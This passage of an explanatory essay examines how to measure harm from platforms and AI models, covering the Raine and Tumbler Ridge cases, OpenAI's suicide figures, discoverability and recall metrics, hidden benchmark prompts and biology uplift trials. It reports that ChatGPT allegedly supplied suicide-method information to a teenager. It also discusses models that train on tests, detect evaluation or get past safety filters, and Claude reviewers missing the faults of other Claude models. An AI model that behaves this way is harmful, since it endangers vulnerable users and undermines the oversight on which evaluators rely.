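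*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is one incident for every 2.3 million flags, a low rate because the first scan looked for a deliberately broad sign, an internet address. Claude's review is somewhat reassuring, but a Claude model may overlook the same things that other Claude models fail to recognise as wrong.

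### The Raine case

Chat services also scan users' conversations with a model. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *Complaint* (2025) contains allegations, not court findings.

The Raines allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, with the rate rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They also allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, that OpenAI never stopped a conversation, and that no safety device alerted his parents or required a handover to human help. They contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal of requests for copyrighted text.

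The number of flags depends on the threshold. By the family's count, 181 of the 377 messages scored above 50% for confidence and 23 scored above 90%. A company that counted only those 23 could report 94% fewer alerts about the same boy than if it counted all 377. The scores also did not track the danger. The last photograph he sent, hours before he died, was directly related to his plan and allegedly scored 0%.

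Scoring messages one at a time is a poor way to detect risk that shows across many of them. One sad message is common and usually needs only a kind answer, but hundreds over several months, from a user the system had recorded as 16, suggest a greater risk. The Raines allege that OpenAI had the technology to analyse whole conversations and didn't use it to intervene.

They make a related criticism of OpenAI's tests. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent single prompts. It scored 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it on conversations with several turns. The two tests used different material, so conversation length may explain only part of the drop. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

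#### OpenAI's answer

In a court filing that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said Adam had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam's father had also seen messages in the transcripts urging his son to seek help, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

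The accusation and the defence both rely on counts, neither of which measures how the messages affected him. The family's account and OpenAI's figure can both be true, because ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and still given dangerous information in between.

Another widely reported count has a similar problem. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, while Adam mentioned it 213 times. A message recommending a suicide helpline would add to ChatGPT's count just as a message encouraging suicide would, so someone has to read the messages to tell the two apart.

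In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify parents if its systems and reviewers detect signs that a teenager is in acute distress. A notification at least reaches someone who can act. But it can also reveal a teenager's distress to parents who are part of the problem, and it does nothing for users who haven't linked their accounts to a parent's.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

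In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic. OpenAI banned the account. Its staff considered referring the case to the police but decided against it, CP24 (2026) reported.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. The victims were her mother, her half-brother, five students and an educator, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack.

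OpenAI has acknowledged the flag, the ban and the decision not to refer, so these facts don't depend on an accusation in a lawsuit. Nobody has established whether a referral would have prevented the attack. That depends on what the police already knew, what they could legally have done and whether that would still have had an effect eight months later.

OpenAI said the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It also warned against enforcing its policies too readily, because a visit from the police can be distressing, according to SeekYourSounds. The provincial government said OpenAI met provincial officials the day after the shooting, at a previously planned meeting, and did not mention its concerns about the account.

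The ban also failed to keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). An enforcement count would record the first ban as one completed action. If OpenAI had found and banned the second account earlier, the count would have risen to two, but she could still have opened a third. Totals such as the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in half a year have the same limitation, because they count accounts, not people.

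#### A lower threshold for calling the police

OpenAI announced changes within weeks. Ann O'Leary, its vice president for global policy, said the company would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*.

A lower threshold for referring accounts to the police will catch more dangerous people but also raise more false alarms. Suppose a company flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. If it refers them all, one referral in 10,000 concerns a future attacker. If reviewers select 1,000 accounts to refer, including five of the ten, the share rises to one in 200, but the company doesn't report the other five. The best threshold depends on how well reviewers can tell real threats from false alarms and how many referrals the police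 can investigate. The same constraints affect companies' reports of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC.

### OpenAI's figures on suicide

Individual cases don't show how many people are at risk. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

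Like Meta's prevalence estimates, these figures include cases in which the company took no action. Small errors can distort them, as OpenAI warned. Suppose its method wrongly counts 0.05% of the users who show no such signs. OpenAI would publish 0.15% if the true share were about 0.10% (800,000 people) and the method caught all of them, but also if the true share were about 0.20% (1.6 million) and it caught only half.

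The figure also counts people who reveal a crisis, whether or not they come to harm. It could rise because more users are suicidal, or because suicidal users have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. That willingness might be a good sign if the chatbot's answers lead them to help.

OpenAI reported that its automated graders rated 91% of the updated GPT-5's answers as meeting its standards, up from 77% for the previous version, in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The share of failures fell by about three-fifths, from 23% to 9%. Clinicians who compared the updated model's answers with GPT-4o's found 52% fewer undesirable ones. The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, which shows how much a result can depend on who does the rating.

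OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not reliably estimate how many people in crisis ChatGPT fails each week. The failure rate in ordinary conversations could be much lower, though it could also be higher in very long ones.

Outsiders can do this arithmetic, send their own conversations to ChatGPT and rate the answers, but to check the 0.15% they would need a random sample of real conversations and the rules OpenAI used to label them. They also can't tell from the published figures how many of the 1.2 million later got help, attempted suicide or died, and OpenAI may not know either.

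### Why single cases can't give a rate

The Tumbler Ridge case shows that flagging a conversation doesn't prevent harm unless the flag leads to action that works. The Raine case shows the same if the family's account of the flags is right. One case is enough to show this, and it can also reveal a particular fault, such as a ban that someone can evade with a second account.

But the public knows about both cases because people died. No lawsuit or police inquiry follows when a flagged conversation leads someone to call a friend, or when the person was never in danger. The known cases are therefore the worst outcomes, and there is no record of how many others there were.

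Suppose 1,000 users would die without intervention. One safety system saves 990 of them and another saves 100. The first leaves ten bereaved families and the second leaves 900, and any one of those families could bring a case much like the Raines'. Even after learning a great deal about that one death, the court would know almost nothing about which system the company was running.

To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know what happened to a representative group of flagged users, and what would have happened to similar people without the intervention. They could compare users just above and just below the threshold for intervention, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did with Facebook comments. Those researchers could see the later comments, but a suicide attempt or a shooting happens outside the chat. To track these outcomes, researchers would have to link conversations to medical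 or police records, and users may have good reasons not to want that.

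## How can a measure be kept close to the harm?

Different faults in a measure need different repairs. If a platform controls what gets counted, an outsider can do the counting. If models may have trained on a test's prompts, the testers can keep the prompts secret. But companies can also learn to score well on a new measure without reducing harm, so each repair needs checking too.

### Searching a platform from outside

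TrustLab, a company that tracks harmful content on social media, hires contractors to search platforms for sensitive topics. Raters label the top five results of each search, and the share they label harmful is the platform's "discoverability". The platform doesn't define what counts as harmful or choose the raters.

*Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content* (Resnick, Wu and Park, 2023), a University of Michigan study, examined this method using three criteria. TrustLab paid for the study but could not stop its publication. Validity means that the metric measures what it is supposed to and allows fair comparisons. Reliability means that repeated measurements agree. Robustness means that a platform can't improve its score without changing what real users see.

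The main threat to validity is the choice of searches. A random sample of users' searches would be ideal, but only the platform has those records. Using the same searches in every country makes comparison easy but misses local matters such as an election. Resnick and colleagues suggest using the same selection process in every country, for example by always taking the best searches for each country's most popular sensitive topics.

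Changing the topics can also move the score when nothing on the platform has changed. Suppose nine topics average 10% harmful results and TrustLab adds a tenth topic with 20%. The plain average rises to 11%. Stock market indexes solve this problem by adjusting the number they divide by. Here the ten percentages add up to 110, so dividing by 11 instead of 10 keeps the index at 10%, and later changes within any topic still move it. TrustLab should also choose new topics for their popularity, not for their harmful results. A topic added at its worst moment will probably improve afterwards, so the index would keep falling even if the platform did nothing.

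Raters make mistakes too. If they recognize 70% of harmful results and wrongly label 10% of harmless ones as harmful, they will label 40% of results harmful on a platform where half are. Resnick and colleagues propose having many raters label a small sample, to learn how often a "harmful" or "harmless" label is right. In this example, 87.5% of results labelled harmful and 25% of those labelled harmless are actually harmful, which gives the correct total of 50%. But these percentages depend on how common harmful results are. If the true share fell to 20%, the old percentages would give an estimate of 39%, so TrustLab would have to repeat the calibration.

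#### The Volkswagen problem

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to switch on their emission controls during official tests. A platform could similarly clean up results only for TrustLab's contractors, whose accounts might stand out because they search constantly and never post. Or it could clean up results for the searches they use. Reuters reported that Meta did this with regulators' searches for scam advertisements.

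Resnick and colleagues suggest adding a few new searches on the same topics each time. If the familiar searches return much less harmful content than the new ones, the platform may be targeting the familiar ones. But a few new searches may not be enough to tell. Five produce only 25 top-five results. If 4% of results are harmful for familiar searches and 12% for new ones, those 25 would include three harmful results instead of the expected one, a difference that could be due to chance.

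A platform could also clean up whole topics, which are harder to keep secret. The best defence is to cover so many topics that cleaning them all up would be real progress. These proposals come from an analysis of the design that used invented numbers, so there is no evidence yet that the checks would catch a platform cheating. Search results also don't show what people see in their feeds or receive in private messages.

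### Measuring what moderation misses

Wei and colleagues want platforms to report recall (the share of violating posts that moderation catches) along with precision, and they worked out a way to estimate recall with less labeling. Recall is hard to estimate because the violating posts that stay up are rare. If they make up 0.05% of visible posts, reviewers would have to label about 192,000 random posts to estimate that share to within a fifth of its value.

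Stratified sampling reduces the work. Software scores every visible post for how likely it is to break the rules and sorts the posts into groups by score. People then label a random sample from each group, and the estimate is

share violating = sum over groups of (group's share of all posts × violating share of its sample)

Reviewers can spend less time on groups in which almost everything is harmless. Poor software makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people make the final decisions. In simulations with news comments, the best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling. The same saving would cut 192,000 labels to 96,000, which would take about 270 hours at ten seconds each, an amount of work a large platform could easily manage.

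Wei and colleagues tried the method on personal attacks in six Reddit communities. Recall was at most 10% in r/politics and at most 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because the researchers couldn't see why moderators had removed each comment, so they counted every removed comment as a personal attack. This could inflate the r/legaladvice figure a lot, because moderators there also remove many off-topic comments. If only one removal in ten was for a personal attack, recall there would be about 34%.

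#### Which posts, and whose rules?

The Digital Services Act leaves two legal questions open. One is whether recall should cover illegal posts or posts that break the platform's own rules. Platforms already have working definitions of their own rules, but people without legal training can't easily apply a criminal statute to thousands of comments. The other is whether to test all visible posts or only those that users have reported, which a platform has a duty to examine. Wei and colleagues think some flexibility is useful because platforms differ. On Snapchat, for instance, most content isn't public, so counting views may make more sense.

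Flexibility also lets a company choose the easiest version of a measure. Suppose it correctly removes 100 posts and leaves 100 violating ones up. Its recall is 50%, but if its reviewers recognize only half of the violating posts left up, it will report a recall of 67%. An outside team could prevent this by labelling the samples. A company could also raise recall by removing everything suspicious, but that would lower precision, so it should report both.

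Like a removal count, recall ignores reach and speed. Weighting each post by its views *before* removal would bring the measure closer to exposure.

### Tests that developers can't see

Secret prompts address a different problem, which is that a model may have trained on the test. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry-backed nonprofit MLCommons, has 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons divided them at random into a practice set of 12,000, which developers can request, and a hidden set of 12,000 for the official grade (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*).

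Because the split is random, the two sets should be equally hard, so comparing a model's results on them can show whether it was trained on the practice set. A model that does clearly better on the practice prompts has probably adapted to them. With sets this large, even a difference as small as 1% unsafe answers on one set and 1.5% on the other is unlikely to be chance.

MLCommons also keeps secret which judge models it uses and how it combines their verdicts. Otherwise a developer could build the same judges into its product, block every answer they flag and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. The rules discourage developers from tuning a model just to refuse the tested topics. They also require an advertised model to have the same standing instructions and safety features as the version tested. MLCommons can permanently ban a developer for breaking these rules, but it relies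 partly on developers' own declarations to detect violations.

#### When hidden prompts leak or age

Evaluators usually have to send their prompts to a company's computers to test its model. The company may promise not to keep the prompts, but the evaluators can't easily check. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which neither side had to show its secrets to the other. The test used a secure enclave, a protected computer that encrypts its memory so that even its operator can't read it. Google loaded a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the independent evaluator AVERI supplied AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. AVERI then judged the answers.

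In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare the problem to a student who sees the exam questions in advance. The pilot made a leak much less likely, but AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. AVERI couldn't inspect some of Google's code because it was proprietary, and a Google service verified that the enclave was running the right software. Trask and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses.

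Prompts also become outdated without leaking, as benchmarks become saturated and people find ways to misuse models that aren't covered by an old test. MLCommons (2026) cites a review that scored 26 AI benchmarks on how long their results are likely to stay useful. The median score was 5 out of 100. AILuminate scored 75, though its designers had already worked through a similar list of possible failures. MLCommons still expects it to degrade, and plans to retire prompts when data show that they no longer distinguish between models.

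Fresh prompts make scores harder to compare over time, since a model may do worse on a new set only because the set is harder. Testers can correct for this by giving some models both sets. MLCommons plans to accept prompts from volunteers and the public, which should make the test more varied, but more people will then have seen some of the prompts.

Keeping test prompts secret can't correct a bad definition of harm or stop a model from detecting that it is being tested. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts are good.

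### Trials of what people can do with a model

A refusal rate doesn't measure whether an answer would have helped anyone do harm. A randomised trial can come closer to measuring this by comparing what people achieve with and without a model. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a refusal benchmark for biology, describes such studies as a direct test of the threat that refusals are meant to address.

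*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced each sample.

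| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the group with models got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

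The trial doesn't show that the models were harmless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so someone who completed the tasks would still be far from making a weapon.

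#### What the trial adds to a refusal rate

The models in the trial ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so the result indicates how much help those filters could have prevented. For the three core tasks, the confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate. If 66 of 1,000 similar novices would succeed with the internet alone, then about 16 to 173 could succeed with models. A model that refused every request would have a 100% refusal rate whether it prevented about 107 successes, the most this range allows, or possibly none.

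The filters were off during the trial, so its results can't show how well they work. To estimate what refusals prevent, a developer needs both figures and some idea of how easily people can bypass the filters or switch to another model.

#### Trials go out of date

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' chats and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments before assembling them by hand. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the model group requested the right fragments but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that clumsy laboratory work was the main obstacle. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, so up to 41% of them succeeded at the practical part, compared with 21% of the 56.

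Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial could well find a larger effect, although better advice wouldn't remove every practical difficulty.

Models already help much more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists that study as having 57 novices, and lists laboratory studies with as few as eight participants.

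#### How a trial could mislead

A company that wants a reassuring result can run a small trial, find no significant difference and present that as evidence of safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, shows how little a small trial can establish, though nothing suggests that Reflection meant to mislead anyone. Reflection tested whether novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with its new model, Beam, than with an existing model, Kimi K3, and used the result as one input to its assessment of Beam's biological risk. The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant.

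Comparing a new model with an older one makes sense if people can already use the older one. But suppose each of five successive models makes success 10% more likely than the last, an increase too small for any trial to detect. All five could pass, although together they would make success 61% more likely. Keeping an internet-only group in every trial would make the total increase easier to see.

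### Several measures and an outside audit

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using a range of measures without combining them into one score, and adding first-hand accounts from the people affected. Several measures are harder to game at once than a single one. Their example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring.

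People can still game seven targets, and Thomas and Uminsky themselves argue that gaming is almost inevitable when a metric has too much power. Tracking more measures also gives a company more favorable results to choose from. If it tracks 20 independent measures and each has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Regulators can limit this by deciding in advance which figures the company must publish.

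Adding measures helps most when the easy way to improve one makes another worse, as with recall and precision. It helps much less when the measures all depend on the same decision, such as how the company defines hate speech. At least one measure should therefore use a definition that the company can't change.

An outside auditor can check the figures only if the auditor chooses the cases. A company that picks 300 decisions for review can leave out the embarrassing ones. If the auditor picks 300 at random and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Auditors also need to be independent of the company that pays them, and should check whether decisions were right as well as whether staff followed the procedure.

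### A choice of measures for sextortion

To check whether it is protecting teenagers from sextortion, a platform could combine four measures other than prevalence estimates, which would miss much of the sextortion because it happens in private messages.

| Measure | Who produces it | How the platform could distort it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned for sextortion | The platform | Ban harmless accounts, or let offenders return and ban them again | Publish the error rate and count repeat offenders separately |
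| Share of bans that were wrong | An auditor, from a random sample | Ban only the most obvious offenders | Also check a sample of user reports that the platform rejected |
| Share of teenagers who receive messages from strangers each month | The platform, with an auditor checking the calculation | Count more strangers as "connections" | Fix the definition in advance |
| Share of teenagers threatened in the past year | An independent survey | Lobby for narrower questions | Keep the wording the same |

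The third measure is a rough estimate of exposure, because most strangers are not offenders. Counting messages from accounts that the platform later banned would be more specific, but that count would fall if the platform stopped banning people.

Here are two ways the next year could go, with invented figures.

| | This year | Next year, case A | Next year, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 10,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
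| Wrong bans | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Teenagers messaged by strangers each month | 30% | 30% | 12% |
| Teenagers threatened in the past year | 2% | 2% | 1% |

In case A, the platform's bans doubled, but wrong bans rose from 1,000 to 8,000 and teenagers were no safer. Bans halved in case B, probably because there were fewer offenders to ban, since fewer strangers could reach teenagers and half as many teenagers received threats. Someone who looked only at the number of bans would conclude that the platform had improved in case A and got worse in case B.

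If messages from strangers fell but threats did not, offenders might have moved to another service, so the survey should ask where the threats took place. It should also be anonymous, because many victims are too ashamed to tell anyone.

The survey comes closest to the harm, but it is slow and needs many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, it would need about 2,300 teenagers each year, and about 73,000 to detect a fall from 2% to 1.8%. A regulator could use the survey to judge large changes over several years and the other three measures to look for problems in the meantime.
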